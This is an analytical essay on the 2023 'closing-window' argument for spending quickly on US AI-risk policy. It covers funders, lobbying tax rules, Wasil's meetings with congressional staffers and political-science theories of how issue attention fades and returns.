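# The argument for spending quickly on AI policy in 2023

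## AI policy and its funders in 2023

The closing-window argument was that politicians' openness to AI risk in 2023 was temporary, so people with money, staff or contacts should use them while it lasted. Some funders and advocates argued this in the months after ChatGPT's release, mainly about US policy. They were worried about catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that advanced AI would help someone build a weapon capable of mass killing, or that people would lose control of AI systems altogether. The argument was more about timing than danger, so two people who agreed about how bad things could get might still disagree about whether to spend a limited budget that year or save some of it.

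### How AI risk reached politics

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT, a conversational AI system that the public could use for free, on 30 November 2022, and followed it with a stronger model, GPT-4, in mid-March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and legal liability for harm. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no major laboratory announced a pause.

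On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a far shorter appeal that asked for much less. Its single sentence called on the world to treat the danger of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world. Leaders of Meta did not sign.

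In June 2023, Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, announced that ordinary committee hearings on AI would not be enough and promised a series of closed meetings between senators and outside experts, later called the AI Insight Forums. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists nine forums between 13 September and 6 December. *2023’s most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that they drew 165 guests in all and that Todd Young, a Republican co-host, found less disagreement among the senators than he had expected.

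While the forums were still running, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions in the order across more than 50 federal entities. Two days after the signing, the British government opened the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries discussed risks ranging from misinformation to loss of control. The summit opened little more than seven months after the pause letter. Ben Garfinkel wrote in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* that policymakers had woken up "quite abruptly". The centre, a research institute then based in Oxford, had worked on AI policy since 2016.

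### Two kinds of window

People who discussed that year's events often spoke of a window, meaning either a policy window or the Overton window. A policy window, the political scientist John Kingdon's term, is a limited period in which policy can change, which happens only when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. The Overton window, named after Joseph Overton, an analyst at a Michigan think tank, is the range of positions that people can voice in politics without being dismissed. The organisers of the May statement were aiming at the Overton window. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they wrote that they hoped to bring extinction risk "further into the overton window", and they proposed no law.

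The eighth Senate forum, on 6 December, showed that the idea of an AI catastrophe was inside the Overton window. Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened it by giving each of seventeen guests thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", slang among AI researchers for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, and their "p(hope)". He asked in earnest, in front of colleagues and staff. Some of those present told Miller that it was surreal to hear the term in a Senate meeting. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations to warn about AI, gave a figure in double digits. Others said zero.

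No bill was close to passing, though. Three months earlier, on 8 September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had published a framework under which companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would need a licence from an independent body. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year. On the day of the p(doom) question, Schumer was warning that comprehensive legislation would be "exceedingly ambitious", and his co-host Mike Rounds was handing the matter to the Senate's committees. Members of the Congress that sat from January 2023 to January 2025 introduced more than 150 bills concerning AI, none of which became law, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University.

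Whether the policy window was open in 2023 depends on the branch of government, because a president can sign an order without a vote in Congress. It also matters which of Kingdon's three ingredients was missing. Garfinkel thought that institutions felt pressure to act but did not know what to do, since "concrete policy proposals are in short supply". A few did exist. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation, was circulating a detailed licensing plan that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet, and RAND's spokesperson later explained that it was not yet final.

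### Who paid

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder of work on AI risk. It advises Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna on how to give away their fortune, and it had supported AI safety since 2015. AI was a modest part of its giving. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) put Open Philanthropy's giving across all causes at more than $750 million a year, even after its available assets fell in 2022. Its public grants database shows roughly $46 million for AI safety in 2023, including technical research as well as policy.

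The Survival and Flourishing Fund was the second-largest funder of AI safety in 2023, giving around $30 million. Most of its money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who also backed Lightspeed Grants, a new programme that planned to distribute about $5 million in its first round. The Long-Term Future Fund worked on a smaller scale. Its typical AI grant was about $25,000, often to an individual researcher, and about 40% of its income in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, both campaigned and funded others. In 2021 it had received a gift of cryptocurrency worth about $665 million at the time.

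Much of the money that four of the five funders could give came from two fortunes, Moskovitz and Tuna's and Tallinn's. Control over the pace of spending was therefore unusually concentrated, and a handful of donors and their advisers could speed up or slow down the whole field by changing their minds.

### What the money bought

Most of the well-documented policy money went to research. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and another $10 million in May for biosecurity, the prevention of engineered or natural pandemics. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had discretion over both grants. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation from October 2023, reported these figures, along with two grants totaling $97 million, made in 2019 and 2021, to Georgetown University's Center for Security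 and Emerging Technology. The Centre for the Governance of AI, whose largest funder was Open Philanthropy, published work on regulating the most capable models and on how governments might use control of computing hardware as a policy tool. It also lent staff to the British ministry responsible for technology.

Funders also paid for fellowships that placed people in government. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people with technical knowledge in Washington offices and pays their salaries. A 1970 statute permits this arrangement. By October 2023 more than a dozen AI fellows were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, and each of Schumer's three co-hosts at the Insight Forums had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Horizon's director,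 Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals or steer fellows to particular offices. The Centre for the Governance of AI also trained newcomers, and increased its seasonal fellowships from 12 places in 2022 to 24 in 2023.

Advocacy, meaning work aimed directly at persuading policymakers or the public, came last and cost the least. The Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy, a new group that wanted permits for high-risk AI systems, registered their first lobbyists only in late 2023. Borderlon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of the year. RAND's AI grant alone was more than 25 times those two sums combined. Competition for lawmakers' attention was also growing. According to figures from the watchdog OpenSecrets in ABC News' *The AI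 industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, 460 organisations lobbied on AI in 2023, up from fewer than 160 the year before.

It is hard to say how much all this achieved. Berger, who runs Open Philanthropy, thought policymakers would have been slower to act without its earlier field-building, and he credited its grantees with contributions to the executive order and the British summit. Politico's reporting, which gave most of its space to critics of the network, also described it as influential, and Bordelon wrote that RAND played a key role in drafting the order. But a funder and its critics both have reasons to rate its influence highly, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

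### Which donors can pay for lobbying

Tax law helps explain why lobbying was such a small part of the total. Most American nonprofits that do research or education are 501(c)(3) charities. Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income, but in exchange the charity must stay out of election campaigns entirely and must not make lobbying a substantial part of its work. Because "substantial" is vague, many charities can choose a numerical test instead. It lets them spend 20% of the first $500,000 of their budget on lobbying and a falling share of the rest, up to $1 million a year. Under that test, a charity with a budget of $2 million could spend $250,000 on lobbying.

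A 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation may lobby for its cause without limit and do some electoral work, but its donors get no charitable deduction. Campaigners often set up both a 501(c)(3) charity and a 501(c)(4). The Center for AI Safety, for example, has a sister advocacy organisation, the CAIS Action Fund.

The strictest lobbying rules apply to private foundations, the charities through which wealthy families usually give. A foundation that pays for lobbying, or earmarks a grant for it, faces a penalty tax. It can still give general support to a charity that does a little lobbying within that charity's own limit. An individual can give to a 501(c)(4) group, but only from taxed income. These rules limit how quickly donors can respond, because a donor who put money into a foundation ten years ago cannot redirect it to lobbying when senators suddenly become interested.

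For a charity, lobbying means trying to influence legislation, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. Advice to the White House on an executive order generally falls outside the definition, as does balanced analysis that leaves readers to draw their own conclusions. A think tank could therefore help with Executive Order 14110 without using any of its lobbying allowance, but it would have used some if its staff had urged senators to vote for a licensing bill. This made charitable money better suited to work with the White House, which acted in 2023, than with Congress, which did not.

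### Spending early and building to last

Front-loading means spending a larger share of a fixed budget early instead of spreading it evenly or saving it. A funder with $10 million for five years could spend $2 million a year, or could front-load by spending $6 million in the first year and $1 million in each of the other four.

Durable capacity means the people, institutions, relationships and prepared proposals that remain useful after attention fades. Berger and Oehlsen use "capacity" in much this way in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, for the trained people and working organisations that a field needs before it can respond to events. A funder can front-load its spending and build durable capacity at the same time. Open Philanthropy committed $55 million to the Georgetown centre before it opened in 2019, when few in Congress were asking about AI catastrophe. In September 2023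 the centre's director testified to a Senate panel about long-term AI risks. Slow spending can also leave little behind, if it pays year after year for campaigns that end when the funding stops.

Some people who did not fear extinction also believed that attention would run out. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought that the focus on cataclysm was "speculative science fiction". Yet he told Politico that people working on AI policy felt they would get "one shot" before Congress lost interest. If they were right, money saved in 2023 might never again buy as much influence. Otherwise, funders who waited a year or two could have given it to a better organisation with a better proposal.

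## The closing-window argument, premise by premise

People who made the closing-window argument in 2023 usually did so in a sentence or two. The Center for AI Policy, for example, announced that other groups were amassing influence for later, while it wanted to pass laws in "this policy window". A statement that short leaves out most of what has to be true before hurrying makes sense. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

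1. Policymakers were unusually open to AI risk in 2023.
2. That openness would soon end.
3. Resources deployed while it lasted would achieve more than the same resources later.
4. The field could turn extra money and staff into good work in time.
5. The harm done by haste would be smaller than the gain.

The first two premises are about politicians, and somebody could believe both and still save the money. Premise 3 fails if the field had too little to offer in 2023, since a good bill might do more with mildly interested senators in 2026 than a vague request would have done with fascinated ones three years earlier. Premise 4 is partly about delay, because a grant made in July might pay for someone who starts work in October and doesn't understand how a committee works until the following spring. Premise 5 is that the gain from acting quickly is larger than the damage haste does through badly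 drafted rules or campaigners who annoy the people they want to persuade.

Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, should give about a one-in-three chance that all five hold. But the premises are not independent. Premises 2 and 4 are in tension, because if the window closes sooner, there is more reason to hurry but less chance that money spent quickly will produce useful work in time.

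This argument is different from one about timelines, the estimates of how soon AI capable of transforming or endangering society will exist. Someone who expects such AI within five years has a reason to spend quickly even if politicians stay interested, because money left over afterwards may be worthless. Greg Colbourn's *AGI rising*, a forum post from May 2023, relied mainly on the timelines argument. Colbourn thought there might be only months left to secure a global halt to the most advanced AI development, and he urged people who were investing in order to give later to join him in selling a significant fraction of their assets. He also wrote of a narrow window, but he expected advances in AI, rather than a loss of political interest, to close it.

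The political version has since come back. In July 2026, after a hack involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, Leong argued in *What should the EA community be doing now* (2026) that the Overton window was wide open again, and warned that the opening after ChatGPT had not lasted. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) describes the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5 as a "brief window of attention" and recommends putting extra effort into advocacy instead of research. That recommendation needs a further premise, because a shortage of time is also a reason to finish research quickly.

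### Fifty to seventy meetings

The best first-hand evidence for premise 1 comes from Akash Wasil, who had about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. He described them that December in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a written dialogue between him, under his forum name Orpheus, and another user, hath.

Wasil had done little policy work before. In March 2023 he started at the Center for AI Safety, where he helped draft the one-sentence statement on extinction. He also worked on the center's reply to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that had asked for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. He wondered how people in Congress would react to his ideas, so he asked 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. The vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer. Most thought that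 somebody should, several encouraged him, and one fairly prominent person told him outright not to go. The trip was his own idea, and he went with his employer's approval.

He got most of his meetings by sending cold emails, including a short mass email to staffers who handled technology policy. In it he introduced himself, described what the center did and said he was preparing a response to the agency. Staffers met him in their offices or over Zoom. Most were legislative assistants or correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director, though he also met a few directors. In the meetings, he introduced AI as a source of global security risks, outlined his regulatory ideas and then waited for questions.

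Wasil had half expected people to laugh at the mention of extinction, but most had no settled opinion and were eager for someone to explain the subject. A typical staffer had many other priorities and wanted to know what a large language model was, or how many companies were building the most advanced systems. Some asked about deepfakes, or how to regulate without losing to China. Others said they could easily see how AI might threaten global security, and a few brought up Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. About a tenth of the offices told him their member was thinking of introducing a bill or playing a central part in someone else's.

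Many staffers, however, were glad that somebody was working on extinction risk but did not intend to work on it themselves. Wasil counted about four who cared a lot about it and were well placed to help move legislation, or roughly one for every 12 to 18 meetings. He thought most of the trip's value probably came from finding these people and getting to know them.

Wasil himself cautioned that friendly meetings may not prove much, since staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and none was going to tell him he had wasted their time. He put more weight on the minority who did something afterwards. Some sent him drafts their offices were working on or introduced him to colleagues, and he met two members of Congress this way.

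A commenter who had tried to work on AI policy in Washington in 2018 pressed the objection much further. The commenter argued that the least powerful offices are the easiest to get into and that their staff are skilled at making visitors feel heard, while bills take shape around the committees and especially their chairs, whom Wasil had not mentioned. Wasil agreed that committees were extremely important. A committee chair largely decides which bills get discussed, and a bill that nobody on the committee champions will usually die there. But the commenter also agreed with Wasil that this was a period of unusual curiosity, so the objection weakens the idea that he was close to influencing a law more than it weakens premise 1.

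His evidence has other weaknesses. He met people who had chosen to answer an email about AI, and he doesn't say how many ignored it. The word "unusually" in premise 1 depends on a comparison with other subjects. He believed he could not have arranged so many meetings on another subject, but he had never tried. He also softened his message by including loss of control over AI in a longer list of dangers and rarely making it his main point, which he later thought was a mistake. The meetings are therefore decent evidence that junior and mid-level staff wanted to learn about AI and did not find its dangers absurd, but much weaker evidence that Congress was open to concerns about loss of control, which motivated most of the funders.

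Wasil was unsure about premise 2. He wrote that it was "unclear how long this will last", and mentioned that offices might make up their minds or that the issue might become partisan. Either would be worse for latecomers than a loss of interest, because another alarming event can revive interest, but an office that has already taken a side will be harder to persuade.

He was more confident that the field had wasted an opportunity. He found its culture "too dismissive of new policy efforts" and too protective of existing ones, and thought this had slowed new work considerably and discouraged newcomers from telling policymakers plainly what they believed. He accepted that it was reasonable to worry about clumsy newcomers damaging other people's work, and he had met people who wanted to work on AI policy without understanding the basic dangers. He wanted experienced people to give specific advice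 about what could go wrong.

His regrets offer support to both sides. Many staffers asked whether he had draft legislation for the licensing system he was describing, and he had none. He made a one-page summary only halfway through the trip, and the response to the agency ran to more than 20 pages, which he later thought was far too long. Better preparation would have made the meetings more useful. But he learned what staffers wanted by meeting them, and most of the people he had consulted beforehand could not have told him.

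### Laws, relationships, staff and money

Even if all this shows that policymakers were open, it does not settle how to respond. People in 2023 drew at least four conclusions about what to do now: pass laws, form relationships, hire, and make grants. They often treated these as one conclusion, although each needs different support.

Passing laws is the most demanding aim, because it requires a finished proposal and openness among committee chairs and party leaders as well as their junior staff. Premise 5 also matters most here, since a bad law can be hard to repeal. The Center for AI Policy wanted legislation at once, and Colbourn wanted an international moratorium. The Campaign for AI Safety, an advocacy group, celebrated "a profound shift in AI policy in just six months" that autumn, pointing among other things to the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework, but complained in the same update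 that no current legislative proposal would prevent or delay superintelligent AI.

People can also want a law without thinking that the chance to pass it is about to disappear. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* in late 2023 that a US moratorium with broad public support on training runs above roughly the current scale would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first. He found various kinds of partial pause much harder to judge. Someone could hold these views while expecting the politics to become easier later. Wasil came back from Washington impressed by how hard it is to get Congress to do anything, particularly when one party holds the Senate and the other the House.

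Forming relationships requires much less. No bill has to be ready, and a contact made in 2023 may still be useful in 2026. The journalist Ezra Klein made this case in a July 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He thought attention had dropped over the previous couple of months because no company had released anything as striking as GPT-4. He expected Congress to legislate after something went wrong, perhaps a death, a failure of critical infrastructure or an enormous scam. Political scientists call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, in which little changes for a long time and then a shock makes change possible.

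Klein argued that when the shock comes, policymakers reach for ideas that are already "on the shelf", from people they know and trust. He advised people worried about AI to publish detailed proposals, let critics test them, build up their own credibility, and work out which members of Congress the others would follow on AI. He put this group at about seven people on any issue. He had been struck by how few of his friends in the field were doing this work. They feared that humanity might die out, but they had not read Schumer's speech on AI and did not know of Ted Lieu, a congressman active on the subject. Meanwhile, policymakers were relying heavily on the heads of AI companies for advice.

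So Klein accepted something like premise 2 but did not conclude that laws had to pass at once. He expected another opening and wanted people to be ready for it. He also doubted that attention leads smoothly to action, because in his experience heated public disagreement often makes it harder for Congress to act. His advice would hold even if interest in AI had not been fading, so it is a safer conclusion than the others. It still carries some risk, because a bad first meeting can do harm.

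A closing window is a rather weak reason to hire, because a new employee takes months to recruit and longer to become useful, and the salary continues after politicians lose interest. Open Philanthropy (2023) had a different reason when it advertised posts that September, which was that its staff lacked the time to assess promising grants. That reason applied whether or not Washington's interest was about to fade.

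A funder can save money more easily than any other resource, so the case for granting it immediately has to show that waiting has a downside. Lightspeed Grants made speed its selling point. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, Habryka (2023) promised an application that took one or two hours and, for applicants who chose the faster track, an answer within 14 days. He linked the programme to the recent rise of interest in AI risk because he expected many new people to want to give and thought they would need a way to find projects. At the end of August, Linch and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* that it "could be an unusually good time to donate". Any fund that is short of cash might reasonably think so, regardless of what is happening in politics. The clearest appeals to a political window in 2023 came from advocates.

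### People who denied the urgency

Matthew Barnett, a researcher at the AI research group Epoch, rejected much of the argument in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), published two days after Biden signed the executive order. The events of 2023 had persuaded him that society would not ignore the danger until it was too late, as people in the field had long assumed it would. Governments were responding even though AI had so far done little harm and had tiny economic effects, and he expected regulation to become stricter and broader as systems grew more capable. He gave a 60% to 90% chance that the US would adopt safety rules before 2035 that included sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models.

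If Barnett was right, premise 2 was close to the opposite of the truth. He also doubted premise 3, because the timing of events suggested to him that new language models had prompted them more than any special effort by campaigners. If so, extra money for campaigning would change little. He worried more that governments would rush into badly designed rules. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which passed with strong support from both parties and made it illegal to break digital locks even when the copying infringed nobody's rights. Some critics think it discouraged cryptography research. Barnett preferred cautious policymaking guided by experts to broad public advocacy, though he did not want anyone to become complacent.

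Readers disagreed about Barnett's account of the causes. One replied that none of these policies had "just happened", because people worried about AI had put a huge amount of work into them, and that the lesson was to do more of what had succeeded. Another pointed to China, which had begun regulating deepfakes and recommendation algorithms although fears of AI catastrophe had less influence there. The Chinese example supports Barnett's claim that governments regulate new technology by default. It is weaker evidence on whether they would regulate the specific dangers that concerned him and his critics, which was the harder part of his prediction.

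Others in the field worried that the public alarm had come too early. If dangerous AI was still more than ten years away, politicians who had staked their reputations on warnings in 2023 might look foolish by 2028, and would then be harder to persuade to act when the danger was near, even if campaigners had used the opening well. The usual answer was that AI would keep doing impressive things in the meantime, so few people would think the warnings had been silly.

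### Whether to lower the funding bar

A funder who accepts the closing-window argument, or who expects dangerous AI soon, can spend faster by lowering the funding bar, the minimum expected value per dollar that a project must offer. In spring 2023, people in the field argued about this on the Facebook page of Kat Woods, whose organisation Nonlinear had set up a network of more than 50 funders to read applications. Wasil (2023) collected the main comments in *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*.

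Thomas Larsen, who evaluated grants at EA Funds and later led the Center for AI Policy, wanted funders to lower their bar for grants. He thought some projects below the bar would clearly do good, since funders had accepted similar ones a year earlier. Most of these funders belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. Larsen calculated roughly that if the movement had $10 billion and ten years before transformative AI arrived, it would be reasonable to spend $1 billion a year. He guessed that it was actually spending $100 million to $200 million a year, a rate at which the money would last 50 to 100 years. But the calculation treats the whole sum as available for AI, and Open Philanthropy was giving most of its money to other causes. The argument also rests on AI timelines, so it would apply equally if politicians had no interest in AI.

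Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, doubted that there was much good work left to fund. He said funders had already set their bar low enough that many of the projects they rejected looked either harmful or unlikely to achieve much. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy likewise thought that a substantial fraction of rejected applications in this area would do harm on average. She added that a harmful project will eventually get funded if it applies to enough funders, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If each funder independently has a 10% chance of mistaking a particular harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one funds it is about 65% with ten funders and over 99% with 50.

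Woods answered that her funders could discuss applications with one another, so their judgments would not be independent. She also thought that evaluating AI safety projects was too difficult for a few funders to be so sure which were harmful. Two other participants thought the warning itself was dangerous because people had used it to keep decisions in the hands of a small group. A funder who shares an unfavourable opinion gains little and may make an enemy, so discussion among funders would probably catch fewer bad projects than Woods hoped.

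Wasil thought many good projects went unfunded because nobody had thought to apply, and that funders could find them by going out and talking to people. He therefore suspected that the bar was the wrong thing to argue about. He listed the 2024 elections, policy infrastructure and public campaigns among the possible uses for large sums over the following year. But he estimated that more than half of the promising projects in governance, policy and communications carried a significant risk of harm.

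In the comments under a copy of this discussion, one person argued that short timelines meant funders should lower the bar and worry less about harm, especially if there were only months to secure a moratorium. Another replied that a funder's caution should depend on what each applicant might do. This commenter thought experts working out specific, verifiable safety standards or ways of governing computing power could do a lot of good, but poorly informed campaigns to slow AI down, with vague or unachievable demands, could provoke opposition that would hurt later, better efforts. The commenter also disputed the idea that almost any action is likely to improve a bad default outcome, because they thought existing work on standards was going well and there was a lot to lose.

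The first commenter then asked how much later these better efforts would arrive. Most of the disagreement depends on the answer. Suppose a campaign has a 10% chance of winning a moratorium worth 100 points and a 30% chance of spoiling later efforts worth 40. The expected gain is 10 points and the expected loss is 12, so a funder should refuse. If there is only an even chance that the later efforts would come in time to matter, the expected loss falls to 6 and the campaign becomes worth funding. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people could agree about a campaign's faults and still disagree about paying for it. A reader of the transcript who feared that the game would end with "a lot of unspent resources" was also assuming that time was short.

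Running a political campaign as if there will be no time for a second attempt is risky, because there may be time, and the damage from the first attempt would remain. When a reader of *AGI rising* told Colbourn to act if he wished but not to "make everything worse", Colbourn answered that things were already really bad and that industry self-regulation had failed. Even if he was right on both points, a clumsy campaign could still make things worse. tlevin, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker writing later and in a personal capacity, thought the image of the Overton window led people to underrate this danger, because nobody accidentally closes a real window while trying to open it. Busy policymakers judge proposals partly by the credibility of the people behind them, and in tlevin's experience the more effective groups in Washington looked for small wins that made the next request smaller. But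 tlevin knew of little systematic evidence on either side and asked readers to send some.

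## Whether the 2023 opening was temporary

Political science supported the expectation that politicians would lose interest in AI after 2023. Researchers had spent half a century describing how subjects rise and fall on the political agenda, and few would have expected any subject to stay near the top for long. But researchers also expected dropped subjects to return, which advocates who argued that the window was closing rarely mentioned.

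### Why attention fades and returns

John Kingdon thought that a policy window requires a problem, a proposal and political will, which develop separately and so line up only briefly. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that political will by itself depends on elections, lobbying and changes in the public mood. "Windows do not stay open for long," Kingdon wrote, as quoted in *Political Change Part 4 Finale* (2008), a blog post about his work. Policymakers have too many other problems and proposals to consider.

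Commons Library's *Resources Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* summarises John Kingdon's reasons a policy window closes. People may think they have fixed the problem, or decide that nothing will happen. The crisis may pass, or a key official may leave. Sometimes people can't agree on a single proposal.

By early 2024, the opening in Washington could plausibly have been closing for several reasons. President Biden had signed an executive order that let officials feel they had dealt with AI. Senator Schumer's AI forums had ended without a bill. Ezra Klein had noticed the previous summer that the shock of GPT-4 was wearing off, and an election that might replace both the president and the Senate's leaders was months away. Akash Wasil had visited congressional offices to describe a licensing system, but he had no draft legislation for it.

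Kingdon thought that people who miss a window must "bide their time until the next opportunity comes along" (quoted in the textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*). Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) are more pessimistic, writing that most windows for major change close before anyone can exploit them, and that attention moves so fast that a solution may have to exist before the window opens. Premise 2 follows fairly easily from these accounts, but they don't imply that 2023 was the last chance.

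*Up and down with ecology* (Downs 1972) attributes the fading to what people learn about costs. Its "issue-attention cycle" begins with a problem that alarms some experts while the public ignores it. A dramatic event then brings "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", in which people are afraid but confident that somebody can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, they learn how expensive a solution would be and that many of them benefit from the problem's cause, as drivers do from the cars that make smog. Interest then declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and by this time the public has usually discovered a newer problem. The fifth stage is a long "twilight realm" in which interest occasionally revives.

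Downs thought public interest in a problem has lasting effects, because governments create offices and programmes while interest is high and these almost always survive. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of the War on Poverty in the 1960s. However, Congress replaced the office within three years of his article and closed its successor in 1981. Some of the office's programmes, such as Head Start for young children, still exist in other parts of the government.

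Downs also limited the cycle to problems that most people do not suffer from, that arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. Catastrophic AI risk in 2023 fitted the first two conditions well, since nobody had yet suffered from it, and AI companies, their investors and millions of users were benefiting from the technology. It fitted the third badly, because companies kept releasing new systems and each release might start people talking again. Someone applying Downs's cycle to AI should therefore have expected interest to return more often than it does for, say, traffic congestion.

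Public concern about the environment, his own example, did not fade completely. According to Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern*, a review of a decade of polling, people largely stopped naming pollution as a problem unprompted but continued to support environmental protection. Resources' *Public Opinion on the Environment* adds that concern intensified again in the early 1980s, when many people felt that two of President Reagan's appointees did not share their commitment to the environment. In between, Congress passed several of the country's main environmental laws, from the Clean Water Act in late 1972 to the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980, evidently without needing the public to be thinking about pollution every day.

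Downs had relied on his own impressions, so Peters and Hogwood looked for the cycle in data for *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985). They coded 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Environmental policy was the most concentrated, with two-thirds of its events in the 1970s and the rest in the 1960s. In five areas, including welfare, transport and defence, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s, is an exception that they do not discuss. By their figures, it had about 16 events a decade both before and after the peak.

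This is decent evidence that governments rarely forget a subject entirely. But the measure is crude, because a reorganisation may change little beyond names. Counting by decade would also hide a lull of a year or two, which is what worried people in 2023.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, the political scientists behind punctuated equilibrium, compare ordinary politics to a thermostat in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*. When one side gains ground, the other organises and pushes policy back towards where it was. At other times change feeds on itself, because politicians copy one another or suddenly begin to judge a familiar subject by a different standard. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, they argue that during these bursts of change enthusiasts create institutions "often in the absence of serious opposing voices", and that decisions made this way can affect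 politics for decades.

Baumgartner and Jones's theory offered advocates in 2023 a strong reason to hurry. If a burst of enthusiasm can build a lasting institution before opponents have organised, a few months of it may achieve more than years of ordinary lobbying. Events that autumn looked somewhat self-reinforcing, with the Senate forums, the executive order and the British summit all falling within a few weeks. But the theory offers no way to tell how long a burst will last, and Baumgartner and Jones think an opposing campaign is common but not inevitable.

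### Three ways for an opening to end

The window for AI policy could close in at least three ways, though advocates tended to speak as if there were only one. Each calls for a different use of money.

Politicians may stop taking meetings about AI only because they are busy with something else, and start again after the next shock. In that case, a lost year does limited damage, and it makes sense to fund preparation by keeping good people employed and writing the bills that were missing last time.

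Undecided people may instead make up their minds, as Wasil feared. Money for briefings and first meetings is most useful before that happens. The briefings and meetings also have to reach both parties, since a party can easily reject an idea that only the other party has heard about.

The opening could also close because opponents organise. Even if attention stayed high and many legislators remained undecided, every proposal would then meet a well-funded campaign against it. In that case, early money should go towards passing a proposal before the opposition is ready. Once it is ready, money should go towards allies, lobbying and elections, which charitable foundations are poorly suited to fund.

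A British example shows how an opening can end while people are still paying attention. Hawkins and McCambridge (2020), in *Policy windows and multiple streams*, studied a plan to set a minimum price for alcohol in England and Wales. The government announced the plan in March 2012, drinks companies fought it, and ministers shelved it in July 2013. Scotland passed the same policy in 2012 and brought it into force in 2018, after a long court battle with the industry. Opponents who defeat a policy under one government may still lose under another, as also happened with AI.

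### The record since 2023

The main turning points in American policy on the most advanced AI systems were these:

| Date | Event | Openness to binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Narrower |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Narrower |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99–1 against blocking state AI laws | Wider |
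| August 2025 | Technology investors and executives launch a political fund with over $100 million | Narrower |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Wider |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act; Trump signs an order against state AI rules | Mixed |
| June 2026 | The federal government seeks early access to new models and makes Anthropic withdraw two | Wider |
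| December 2026 | Three major proposals on frontier AI are before Congress, none of them law | Wider |

### Attention kept rising

Almost no count of political activity shows interest in AI falling after 2023. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* found that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose by 21.3% in 2024. American federal agencies issued 59 AI-related regulations that year, up from 25 in 2023. States passed 131 AI laws in 2024, up from 49 the year before. *Five AI policy takeaways from the new Stanford HAI Index Report* says state legislators proposed 629 in 2024, so about one in five passed.

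States passed a record number of AI-related bills in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*, report that 38 states enacted roughly 100 AI laws that year. That is fewer than the 131 Stanford HAI reports for 2024, so the two sources are probably counting different things.

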